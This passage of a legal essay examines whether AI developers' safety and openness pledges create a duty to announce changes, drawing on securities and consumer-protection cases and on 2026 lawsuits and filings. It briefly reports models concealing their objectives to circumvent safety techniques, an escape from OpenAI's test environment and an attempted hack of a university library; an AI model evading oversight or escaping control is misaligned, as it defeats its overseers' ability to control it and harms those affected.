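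### When keeping a promise would do harm

Defenders of revisable policies have a good argument against a duty to perform. OpenAI's founders promised openness in 2015. If one of the company's models could now help a stranger make a biological weapon, publishing everything about it would be reckless, and a law requiring OpenAI to do so would be bad. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing while careless rivals continue. Both arguments depend on facts that nobody knew when the companies made their promises.

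The law rarely makes a promise completely irrevocable. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money in his will to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States had abolished slavery by the time the Massachusetts courts decided in 1867 what to do with the money. The trustees could not spend it as Jackson had directed, but they could not choose a new purpose by themselves either. The court directed the money towards educating people who had been freed.

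A developer's pledge could work the same way. The developer could ask to be released when the facts changed, but it would have to convince somebody else that they had changed. Anthropic's escape clause left that judgement to Anthropic, as does version 3.0. A regulator or an independent trust could decide instead, though it would need enough expertise to assess the claim and would have to answer within days if a rival was about to release a dangerous model. Few such bodies exist. Anthropic says it cannot get broader outside review of its Risk Reports because there are no well-established organisations to do it, and GovAI's analysts reply that Anthropic could do more to help create them.

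The danger of being bound also varies from one promise to another. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. It is hard to think of new facts that would make keeping either promise dangerous to the public. The same is true of the 15 percent pledge, though a developer that kept it for three years might lose its lead over a rival and perhaps a great deal of money. A promise to release the weights of every future model is riskier, because it could force the developer to publish something it could never take back.

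## Which safety and openness statements are definite enough to update

Most of what developers have said is more definite than a slogan but less exact than the 15 percent pledge, and the four views differ over how much of it people were entitled to rely on. Supporters of the narrow view tend to read safety commitments as forecasts or advertising. Those who want a duty to update or to perform reply that developers wrote "we commit" because they wanted people to rely on it. Legislators can partly avoid the argument by listing the documents a developer must keep current, but someone still has to classify commitments made elsewhere. American judges have sorted company statements this way for decades, usually after a scandal or an accident lowered the company's share price.

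### Ethics and compliance

Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in August 2010, after an investigation into his dealings with a contractor found inaccurate expense reports. The company had promoted a code of conduct that stressed honesty and integrity. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*, shareholders argued that his behaviour had made the code and the company's promotion of it misleading. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in 2017. It regarded a code of ethics as inherently aspirational, because a code tells employees how to behave and does not guarantee that they all will. If it were a guarantee, almost any misconduct at a company with a code would be securities fraud. SEC rules also push listed companies to publish such codes, so investors learn little from a company having one.

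The health insurer Cigna made somewhat more specific claims. It told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and expected to keep spending "significant resources" on compliance. Its code of ethics included a responsibility to "act with integrity in all we do". Between April 2014 and December 2015, regulators sent Cigna more than 75 notices about failings in its Medicare business, and in January 2016 they barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers.

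Judge José Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, called Cigna's code "a textbook example of 'puffery'". The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' case at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Cabranes found the company's statements about procedures and resources too generic to reassure a reasonable investor, especially as Cigna had surrounded them with remarks about how complex and changeable the regulations were. He contrasted them with the prospectus of JinkoSolar, a Chinese manufacturer, which described its pollution equipment and said its environmental teams were "on duty 24 hours". The same court had earlier found that description specific enough to support a claim.

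*Singh* does not protect everything a company puts in a code of conduct. In a later decision, described in A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings*, a judge refused to read *Singh* as a blanket rule about such codes. According to Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen, some courts have since accepted claims based even on standard aspirational wording, and Signet Jewelers agreed to pay $240 million to settle one such lawsuit.

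A safety framework is harder to dismiss as puffery than a code of ethics because developers use it to describe what the company itself will do, and before 2026 no American law required them to publish one. But a sentence such as "we take the risks of AI seriously" would probably be puffery under either decision, even in a safety framework.

### Safety claims that people could check

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety was "job one every day" and that it was a "recognized industry leader in safety". It had also published its rate of injuries that cost a miner at least a day of normal work: 2.05 per 200,000 hours worked in 2007, 1.93 in 2008 and 1.67 in 2009. Five months after the explosion, it revised these figures to 2.63, 2.52 and 2.33. The revised rate for 2009 was about 40 percent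 higher than the original.

The injury rates were false when Massey published them, so they needed correcting. The slogans were a harder case, and Massey argued that they were puffery. In March 2012, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia rejected that defence in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* and denied the motions to dismiss. The judge reasoned that people could test whether Massey led the industry in safety. For example, inspectors had issued 124 citations at Upper Big Branch in the first three months of 2010. Massey had also linked safety to its profits when it addressed investors, which made it harder to argue that investors would ignore the subject. The case settled for $265 million, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a page by Labaton, the investors' law firm.

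Two weeks after the Massey explosion, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. BP, which was using the rig, had been promising to improve its safety since an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, had given BP ten recommendations in January 2007. In *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, Judge Keith Ellison (2012) sorted dozens of BP's later statements largely by whether anyone could measure them.

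Ellison dismissed general claims of "progress" on safety as "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable", a phrase he took from an earlier case. But BP had also said it was "making good progress in addressing the recommendations of the Baker Panel", and Ellison held that investors had adequately alleged this was false, because that progress could be measured against the panel's list. He reached the same conclusion about BP's claim that it could recover some 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day. By the investors' account, about 60,000 barrels a day escaped from the well, and after seven weeks BP was recovering only 15,000. He found "strengthening our safety culture" too vague, but "BP does not tolerate retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns" definite enough, because investors could point to workers who had complained and suffered for it.

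Ellison added that if a company repeats a promise of progress often enough, the repetition can amount to a claim that the company is complying now. Developers often cite their commitments in speeches, testimony and job advertisements, and each repetition makes it harder to call the original a passing expression of hope.

The BP and Massey rulings aren't fully consistent. BP's executives repeatedly called safety their "number one priority", which Ellison treated as too vague on its own, while the challenge to Massey's "job one" survived. The most likely explanation is that Massey had presented the slogan together with its injury rates. In 2018, another Texas judge was stricter and dismissed a lawsuit over the oil company Anadarko's statements about the safety of its gas wells, though she let the investors try again. Shearman's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action*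 reports that she found all but one of the statements to be opinion or corporate cheerleading.

Overcoming the vagueness objection was not enough to win the BP case either. Ellison granted part of BP's motion to dismiss in 2012, and did so again after the complaint was revised (*In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, Ellison, 2013). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2014) then refused to let investors who had bought before the explosion sue as a class over BP's safety claims.

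Boeing's statements have led to several lawsuits. After the first of two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". In September 2022 it paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying them. Shareholders had also sued in Illinois over Boeing's response to the crashes, and their case continued after Judge John Tharp (2022) ruled on Boeing's motion to dismiss in *In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Securities Litigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit* (2026) reported in March that the investors could sue as a class. Two weeks later, another Illinois judge dismissed most of a parallel case by investment funds (A&O Shearman, *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class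 Action*, 2026).

A separate lawsuit in Virginia involves a commitment more like the AI ones. Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Litigation* explains that after the crashes Boeing committed itself to ending "traveled work", the practice of moving a plane down the assembly line before workers at one station have finished. This commitment was concrete and within Boeing's control, and outsiders could not easily see whether the company was keeping it. After a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, investors sued over Boeing's statements about safety. The Fourth Circuit reversed the certification of the investors' class in July 2026 because their expert had offered only a "menu of options" for calculating damages, not because Boeing's words were vague, according to Jones Day's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Securities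 Fraud Case* (2026).

### What a warning can do

A company can also make a definite forecast less risky by adding a warning. Under the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a forecast cannot support a fraud claim if the company paired it with a warning so specific that no reasonable investor would have relied on the forecast alone. Congress put a similar rule in the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Unlike the safe harbour, the doctrine is not limited to companies that report to the SEC, so a privately held developer could use it.

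The 2010 ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Illinois State Board of Investment v. Authentidate Holding Corp* is a good illustration because Authentidate made nearly the same forecast twice in one day. The company had a contract with the US Postal Service that set revenue targets, and its sales were far below them. On 8 September 2004, it predicted in a press release that an amendment to the targets "will be completed shortly", but warned that there was "no guarantee" of an agreement. On a conference call that day, it said it was "very confident" that the parties would sign soon. Investors alleged that by December the company knew the Postal Service would not agree, and that it failed to tell the market.

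The Second Circuit held that Authentidate had a duty to update what it had said on the call. The company's opening mention of "certain risks and uncertainties" did not alert anyone to the particular risk that the talks would fail. The forecast in the press release was also definite enough for investors to keep relying on, and would have needed an update, but the "no guarantee" warning defeated that part of the claim. Warnings could not protect Authentidate's statements in February and May 2005 that it believed it had fixed its shortfall, because those statements concerned the present. The judges were reviewing a dismissal, so they assumed that the allegations were true. Their order is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

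The ruling on the press release is open to criticism because warning investors that talks may fail is different from telling them that the talks have failed. The judges recognised this difference elsewhere in the same order. Authentidate argued that investors could not have relied on the contract because the Postal Service could cancel it at any time. The judges answered that a reasonable investor might see a significant difference between a right to cancel and the actual collapse of talks meant to save the contract.

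Suppose a developer says, "We expect to publish our safety report on the day of release, but outside testers may need longer." If the testers take three more weeks, the developer has misled nobody, but if it decides in the meantime to stop publishing safety reports, the warning is no defence, because it covered only delays by the testers.

### What courts have made of AI statements

Polek's *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (2026) counts about 16 class actions that investors filed in 2025 over what companies said about AI, roughly 8 percent of all federal securities class actions that year. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined nine early rulings in cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the judge dismissed at least part of the case. The table lists some of the disputed wording, all of which courts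 considered at the pleading stage.

| Company | Words at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | "Superhuman" | Too vague |
| Tesla | Safety "bears out in the statistics" | Specific enough, but the lawsuit failed |
| Cruise (General Motors) | "Safer than a human driver" | Dismissed |
| Cruise | "Fully driverless" | Dismissed |
| Cruise | "The human out of the loop" | Allowed to proceed |
| Cruise | "Level 4 autonomy" | Allowed to proceed |
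| GigaCloud | "Complex AI software" | Allowed to proceed |
| GitLab | "We already have 14 AI features" | Dismissed |

In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, which a California judge dismissed in September 2024, investors alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had exaggerated how safe and capable its self-driving technology was and how soon it would be ready. Jacobsen and Liu (2026), in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions*, explain that the judge treated "superhuman" and the aim of getting "as close to perfection as possible" as vague optimism, but not references to statistics and "objective numbers" about the low likelihood of injury, because people could check them.

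In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a dismissal in what appears to be the same case, according to *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026). The judges distinguished Musk's claim that people drive more safely with the technology's help from a claim that the technology drives more safely than people. Tesla had also warned that the technology was "highly complex", which made it harder to infer fraud from a missed deadline.

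The March 2025 Cruise decision is more puzzling. Cruise was General Motors' self-driving taxi business, and one of its cars had struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the street. Pao and colleagues conclude that technical language is riskier than plain English, because the judge rejected the claim over "fully driverless" cars but not the one over "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering standard he could not easily assess. Law360 says the first claim failed because the companies had consistently explained that "fully driverless" meant no safety driver in the car, and had disclosed that people could help remotely. Law360's explanation is better, because "the human out of the loop" is also plain English and the judge let the claim over that phrase proceed.

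If that is right, whether a statement is definite enough depends on whether the company has told people what its words mean. Developers define many of their own terms, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 or OpenAI's "High" capability, and they can hardly call a term a slogan once they have published a definition of it.

A number in a company's statement is not enough by itself to sustain an investor lawsuit. GitLab, a software company, won dismissal of such a suit in August 2025 even though one of its statements gave a count of AI features. The investors had not shown that the company's statements were false, and GitLab had often softened them with phrases such as "we believe". Investors in GigaCloud, which runs an online marketplace, alleged that its "complex AI software" for logistics was really a system of manual calculations that needed 100 IT staff. They did better in January 2025 because nine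 former employees supported their account.

These cases concern what a product could do or when it would be ready, and none tested a pledge about how a developer would behave. They help show which words are definite, but not when an update is due.

### Five statements

The duty proposed earlier would apply only to specific statements about conduct the developer controls, and only while people can reasonably rely on them. Five statements from four developers show how much the wording affects whether the duty applies.

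- **Anthropic, September 2023.** "We commit to pause the scaling" of new models, or delay releasing them, "whenever" the company's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures.
- **OpenAI, July 2023.** "We are dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the superalignment problem, over the next four years.
- **Google, July 2023.** As a signatory of the White House commitments, it agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".
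- **OpenAI, December 2015.** Researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", and any patents "will be shared with the world".
- **Meta, July 2024.** "Meta is committed to open source AI."

| | Anthropic: pause | OpenAI: 20 percent | Google: reports | OpenAI: openness | Meta: open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Medium | High | Medium | Low on research, high on patents | Low |
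| Control | High | High | High | High | High |
| Time limit | None | Four years | Until regulation covers the same issues, with no deadline for each report | None | None |
| Hedging | Exception for an extreme emergency | None about computing power | May withhold some dangerous findings | "Strongly encouraged" | None in the sentence, but a condition in an earlier interview |
| Reserved right to amend | Yes, with notice | No | No | No | No |
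| Likely audience | Recruits, critics, governments | Researchers, governments | Users, governments | Researchers, donors | Businesses building on Meta's models |
| Definite enough? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for a reversal | Not by itself |

Anthropic's commitment to pause would trigger the duty. The company named an action entirely within its control, and wrote "commit" and "whenever" where it could have written "expect" and "may". It reserved a right to revise the policy, but said it would record any change in the document before acting on it, so the commitment still stood.

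A sceptic could answer that the promise depended on an event that never happened. Anthropic would also have decided for itself whether the event had happened, partly by ASL-4 standards it had not yet written. This is a serious objection to enforcing a pause, since a court would struggle to decide when the pause was due, but a much weaker objection to requiring an update. An insurer that cancels a family's fire cover should tell them even if their house has never caught fire, because they have been relying on being covered if it did.

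**OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge** is the most definite of the five. OpenAI warned that it might not solve the scientific problem, but that warning did not cover providing the compute.

The case against a duty here rests on two phrases. "Secured to date" tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If it had 100 units then and 400 two years later, its pledge to safety research was still 20 units, or 5 percent of the new total. A falling share would therefore not contradict the pledge. "Over the next four years" also left the timing open, so OpenAI could still have caught up after 2024.

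As with the 15 percent pledge, the point about timing holds only if OpenAI had a plan for catching up, and outsiders do not know whether it did. The wording is definite enough for a duty to update, but the public evidence does not establish that OpenAI breached such a duty.

**Google's pledge to publish reports** is a harder case. The White House text listed what the reports should contain but did not define "significant" or set a deadline. Most readers would still expect a report at about the time of release, since its purpose is to tell people about a model's limits before they depend on it. One late report is at most a lapse, but a duty to update would arise if Google adopted a general practice of publishing only after a model had left its experimental stage, because few readers would guess that from the pledge.

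Even if Google always understood the pledge this way, the public's reasonable reading should count for more, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Google could also argue that the pledge has lapsed, because the signatories meant to keep it only until regulation covered the same issues, and California has required safety reports since January 2026. That is a fair argument about future models, but not about the Gemini release of March 2025.

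**OpenAI's founding statement** in 2015 strongly encouraged publication. Occasionally holding back a dangerous result would be consistent with that, but a general policy of keeping the methods behind its main models secret would make the statement untrue. On that basis, OpenAI's decision about GPT-4 called for a notice that referred to the 2015 announcement. The clause on patents is firmer, and a decision to keep patents for OpenAI's exclusive use would contradict it directly.

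By March 2023, people may no longer have had good reason to rely on the announcement, which was more than seven years old and came from a time when OpenAI was a very different organisation. This objection largely succeeds for secrecy on safety grounds, because the Charter had given notice of it, but it is less convincing for secrecy on competitive grounds.

Meta's commitment to open source would not trigger the duty by itself. Zuckerberg did not say in that sentence which models Meta would release, when, or for how long. Like BP's general talk of "progress", the commitment came with no standard to measure it by. A business that complained in 2026 would have to explain why the sentence covered the model that Meta kept closed.

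The business's best reply would be that software developers could reasonably have taken "committed" to mean that more open models would follow. Zuckerberg wrote the letter partly to persuade them to build on Meta's models instead of closed ones, and published it alongside a major new open model. Stiefel's former employee won his case over a phrase that was not much more precise, because of what it meant to the people who heard it. This reasoning supports the view that Meta should have explained its change of direction more clearly, but it hardly establishes the day on which an update was due. If Zuckerberg had written that Meta would release the weights of its most capable model every year, there would have been little dispute about what Meta had promised.

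## Who could enforce the duty

OpenAI's pledge to give 20 percent of its computing power to safety research was definite enough to need an update, but a developer that never publishes an update risks little unless somebody can sue or fine it. In the United States, investors, federal agencies, state attorneys general and private groups can all act against misleading statements, though none has general authority over outdated promises. Each must connect the developer's silence to something more specific, usually a purchase of shares or a sale to a consumer, and many safety commitments have little to do with either.

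### Investors and the problem of loss

Investors can sue a privately held developer under Rule 10b-5, but without a public market price they usually have to prove that they knew of the pledge and relied on it. A large investor can protect itself better by refusing to buy shares unless the developer agrees by contract to report any change to its safety policy. It could then sue for breach without proving fraud. But it could also waive the clause, and it would have no duty to tell anyone else what it learned.

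More developers now have public shareholders. Shares in Meta and Google's parent company have traded for many years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic did so in November. OpenAI filed a confidential draft for an IPO in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but in late October Parekh (2026) wrote in a newsletter post, *AI*, that the offering was "now expected next year".

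Investors in a listed company may find loss the hardest thing to prove, because abandoning a safety commitment can make the company more valuable. Suppose a developer has promised to run a test that costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose also that an accident would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Dropping the test would save the developer $200 million a year and add $100 million to its expected accident costs, leaving shareholders an expected $100 million a year better off. It would also cost the public an expected $900 million a year. The share price may well rise when the news comes out, leaving shareholders with no loss to sue over.

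Anthropic's history is consistent with this, though many other things affected its value. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. In May it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and on its first day of trading in November the market briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who bought shares before February because of the promise would probably have made a large profit.

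A fall in the share price is more likely after an accident. The lawsuits against Massey, BP and Boeing all followed deaths. If a developer's model caused a disaster, investors might learn that the company had stopped running a promised test two years earlier. They would have lost money, though the developer would argue that the accident caused the loss, rather than its silence about the test. The risk of such a lawsuit might persuade a cautious lawyer to recommend publishing a notice. But any damages would go to people who had traded the shares, and the developer would not have to resume the test.

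Shareholders can sometimes sue directors on the company's behalf instead. Under the law of Delaware, where Boeing, Anthropic and many other companies are incorporated, directors must try in good faith to oversee the risks most important to the business. In 2021 a Delaware judge let such a lawsuit proceed against Boeing's directors, who allegedly had no system for monitoring the safety of its planes. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million from insurers and required it to add a director with aviation safety experience. Such lawsuits can change how a company manages safety, but they concern oversight rather than candour, so a board that had studied the risks carefully and then quietly dropped a pledge would have a good defence.

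### Anthropic's registration statement

Investors have an easier claim if the misleading statement is in the registration statement for a public offering. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if any part of that document was materially untrue or misleading when it took effect. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and usually do not have to prove that they relied on the statement. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Suppose the developer in the computing example goes public in November, and lawyers unaware of the September cut repeat the January pledge in the prospectus. Their ignorance would not protect the company from a Section 11 claim, though it might defeat a fraud claim.

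Section 11 does not create a lasting duty to update, because it tests a registration statement as of a single date. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement had taken effect on 18 November and that the offering had closed two days later. If Anthropic abandons a commitment in 2027, that will not make the statement untrue in retrospect. For 25 days after such an offering, dealers generally must give buyers the prospectus, and companies normally supplement it if something important changes. After that, Anthropic's main disclosure duties will come from its annual and quarterly reports, so Judge Easterbrook's argument about periodic snapshots now applies to it.

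Section 11's damages formula also limits what investors can recover. It counts only losses below the offering price, which was $83 a share. Constantin reports that trading opened at $111.50. An investor who bought at that price and sued when the shares were worth $70 would have lost $41.50 a share but could recover at most $13 of it. If the shares were worth $90 when she sued, she could recover nothing.

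She would also have to show that her shares came from the offering. In a 2023 case about the messaging company Slack, the Supreme Court held that Section 11 protects only buyers of shares covered by the misleading registration statement. Anthropic's early investors hold shares that the statement does not cover, and once they sell these on the open market, a later buyer will struggle to prove which kind she bought. The seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the offering, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, cannot use Section 11 for those shares because Anthropic did not register them.

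Anthropic's statements to investors about safety range from vague to exact. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic refers to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". A court would probably call that puffery. On the same page, Anthropic states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and that a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. These facts can be checked, and Anthropic repeated them in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the day before the registration took effect.

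A promise about governance can be precise but weak. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, an investor who saw them do so could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility.

Anthropic was also frank about the dangers, which take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages by the count in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

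Anthropic told investors in a filing roughly what it had told the public in February about slowing down. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company said it advocates industry-wide standards to keep AI's abilities from outpacing safety and security measures. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, and thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to pay for safety. An investor who read it would therefore have had little reason to expect a unilateral pause.

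Warnings like these would help Anthropic if investors sued after an accident, but much less if it had already abandoned a safeguard and said only that safeguards might fail. Facebook once warned investors that people might misuse its users' data, although it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over that warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

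### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC can sue over misleading statements to investors without proving that anyone relied on them or lost money, so it would be a better enforcer than shareholders when breaking a pledge has raised the share price. It must show scienter under Rule 10b-5, but it can bring some claims about the sale of securities by showing only carelessness. It can seek fines, make a company give up its gains and ask a court to bar executives from running listed companies.

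The SEC has already brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private company that had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app. He had told investors that AI completed the purchases, but contract workers allegedly made them by hand.

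The Nate case shows that a developer can attract the SEC's attention without being listed on a stock market. But in all these cases the SEC alleged that a statement was false when it was made. The SEC could sue over the January pledge only if a court accepted a duty to update, or if the developer later repeated the pledge or told a half-truth about it.

The SEC could avoid that difficulty by making a rule. In 2023 it added material cybersecurity incidents to the events that listed companies must report within four business days, and it could add abandoning a published safety commitment. But the rule would still apply only to changes that matter to investors, and it would not cover OpenAI until the company went public.

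### The Federal Trade Commission and changed privacy promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered a loss.

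The Federal Trade Commission's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, is one of the closest precedents for a duty to update. Gateway promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It also promised to tell them about any material change to the policy and give them a chance to opt out. In April 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges of customers' children. It rewrote the policy in June to permit this, but did not notify customers.

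The FTC alleged that renting out the data had made Gateway's original promise false, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information families had provided under the old one. It also alleged that failing to give notice of the change was a separate deception, because Gateway had promised to do so. In the settlement, Gateway agreed not to apply future policy changes to old data without customers' consent and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

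Anthropic has similarly promised to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect. If it secretly switched to a different version, the FTC could make the same argument about the missing notice. Gateway's customers had a stronger complaint in one respect, because they had already handed over their data and the company still had it. A hospital halfway through a three-year contract is in a comparable position, but someone who has only read the policy is not.

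FTC cases about data transfers go further. American companies could receive personal data from Europe more easily if they joined Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme that required them to certify each year that they met its privacy standards. In January 2014 the FTC announced settlements with twelve companies, including BitTorrent and three American football teams, that had let their certifications lapse but still claimed to hold current ones. Some of these claims would have been true when the companies first posted them, but the FTC judged them by what a consumer would believe on reading them later. By that standard, an undated page announcing the January pledge would be deceptive after September.

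The agency settled these cases, so no court tested its reasoning. Materiality would also be harder to show for many AI commitments. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a developer could try to rebut this by arguing that few people choose a chatbot based on how much computing power its maker spends on safety research. In a case about Anthropic's old promise to pause, the FTC could cite the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which the insider accepts that "Anthropic is responsible for" the impression that it had bound itself, but the agency would still have to connect that impression to customers' decisions.

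The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. An order against a developer could require it, for 20 years, to announce changes to its commitments, which would amount to a duty to update for that one company.

Whether the FTC would pursue such an order depends on politics. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden and seek to undo orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC also has little authority over genuine non-profits, so it would struggle to base a case on the statement OpenAI made when it was founded as a non-profit in 2015. If the agency does nothing, members of the public cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

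### Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

Most states have consumer protection laws like the FTC's, which their attorneys general can enforce. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance. Florida wants a court order to stop the alleged deception and abate the nuisance. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

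Florida challenges OpenAI's safety claims, from general statements, such as that safety is "core to our mission", to assurances that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. The state also objects to advertisements that encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with their health care, a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business but did not disclose that it makes mistakes. It cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

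The state then argues that ChatGPT is not reliable or trustworthy, citing an international study that found errors in about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about the news. Florida is arguing here that OpenAI's claims are false and its advertisements are half-truths, and it can do so without a duty to update.

The complaint also recounts how OpenAI retreated from its founding promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", up to October 2025, when it ended its cap on investors' profits. Florida includes this in its account of the company's history, before the part on how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT. The promise would be an awkward basis for a consumer claim. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, more than three years after publicly creating the for-profit arm, so few customers could say they signed up believing the company sought no profit.

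State consumer law could still apply to some abandoned commitments. Suppose a developer advertises that teenagers' accounts use a more cautious version of its model, then stops using that version but keeps running the advertisement. An attorney general could argue that the advertisement is false now, even if it was true when it first ran. That argument is much weaker for a 2023 blog post that the company no longer uses to sell anything, even if researchers and officials still cite it.

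State officials can also obtain internal documents, which private critics usually cannot. Florida may seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and if a court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, the total could far exceed the $1 million per violation that California's SB 53 allows. But each attorney general chooses which cases to bring, and complaints from parents whose children were harmed are likely to seem more urgent than complaints from researchers who relied on a computing budget.

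### The non-profits' suit in California

In November 2026 four non-profit groups, including the long-established consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a San Francisco court. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the danger of AI systems rather than with broken pledges. The groups cite the July escape from OpenAI's test environment and other incidents, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library. They seek a court order instead of damages, arguing that developers do not understand their models, cannot reliably control them and have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm".

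Much of their evidence comes from the developers. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite the warning about insurance in Anthropic's registration statement. Such candour helps protect Anthropic from claims by its investors, but other plaintiffs can use it as evidence against the company. If the groups won, developers might have to restrict their models, but the case would not necessarily establish a duty to announce policy changes.

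Another lawsuit under the same law could challenge an abandoned pledge. The main obstacle would be standing, the right to bring the case. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. A plaintiff who alleges deception must generally also show that she relied on it.

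A paying customer might be able to enforce the duty. In 2011 California's Supreme Court let buyers of Kwikset locks sue over false "Made in U.S.A." labels, even though the locks worked. The buyers said they would not have bought the locks without the label, so they had spent money because of it. A subscriber who chose a developer's chatbot because of the January pledge, and kept paying after September, could argue the same. Users of the free version and bystanders whom the developer had put at greater risk would probably have no claim.

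An organisation can sometimes gain standing by using its own resources to respond to the conduct it challenges. In 2023 the same court held that the California Medical Association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. A watchdog group that had spent hundreds of hours warning the public about a developer's hidden changes might therefore have standing, but it would have to show that it tracked those changes in response to this developer's conduct and not just as part of the group's ordinary work.

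The available remedies suit a duty to update fairly well. A private plaintiff cannot get damages, but she can recover money the developer took from her and ask the court for an injunction, which could require the developer to publish the missing notice. Supporters of the duty want that notice most, and it would help everyone who had relied on the pledge, including people who could not have sued.

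A group might also argue that breaking SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under California's Unfair Competition Law. California courts often let private plaintiffs bring such claims even when the underlying statute gives them no right to sue. A developer would reply that SB 53 leaves penalties to the Attorney General. The group could answer that it wants an injunction, not a penalty, but it would still have to meet the standing rule.

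### Nike and speech on public issues

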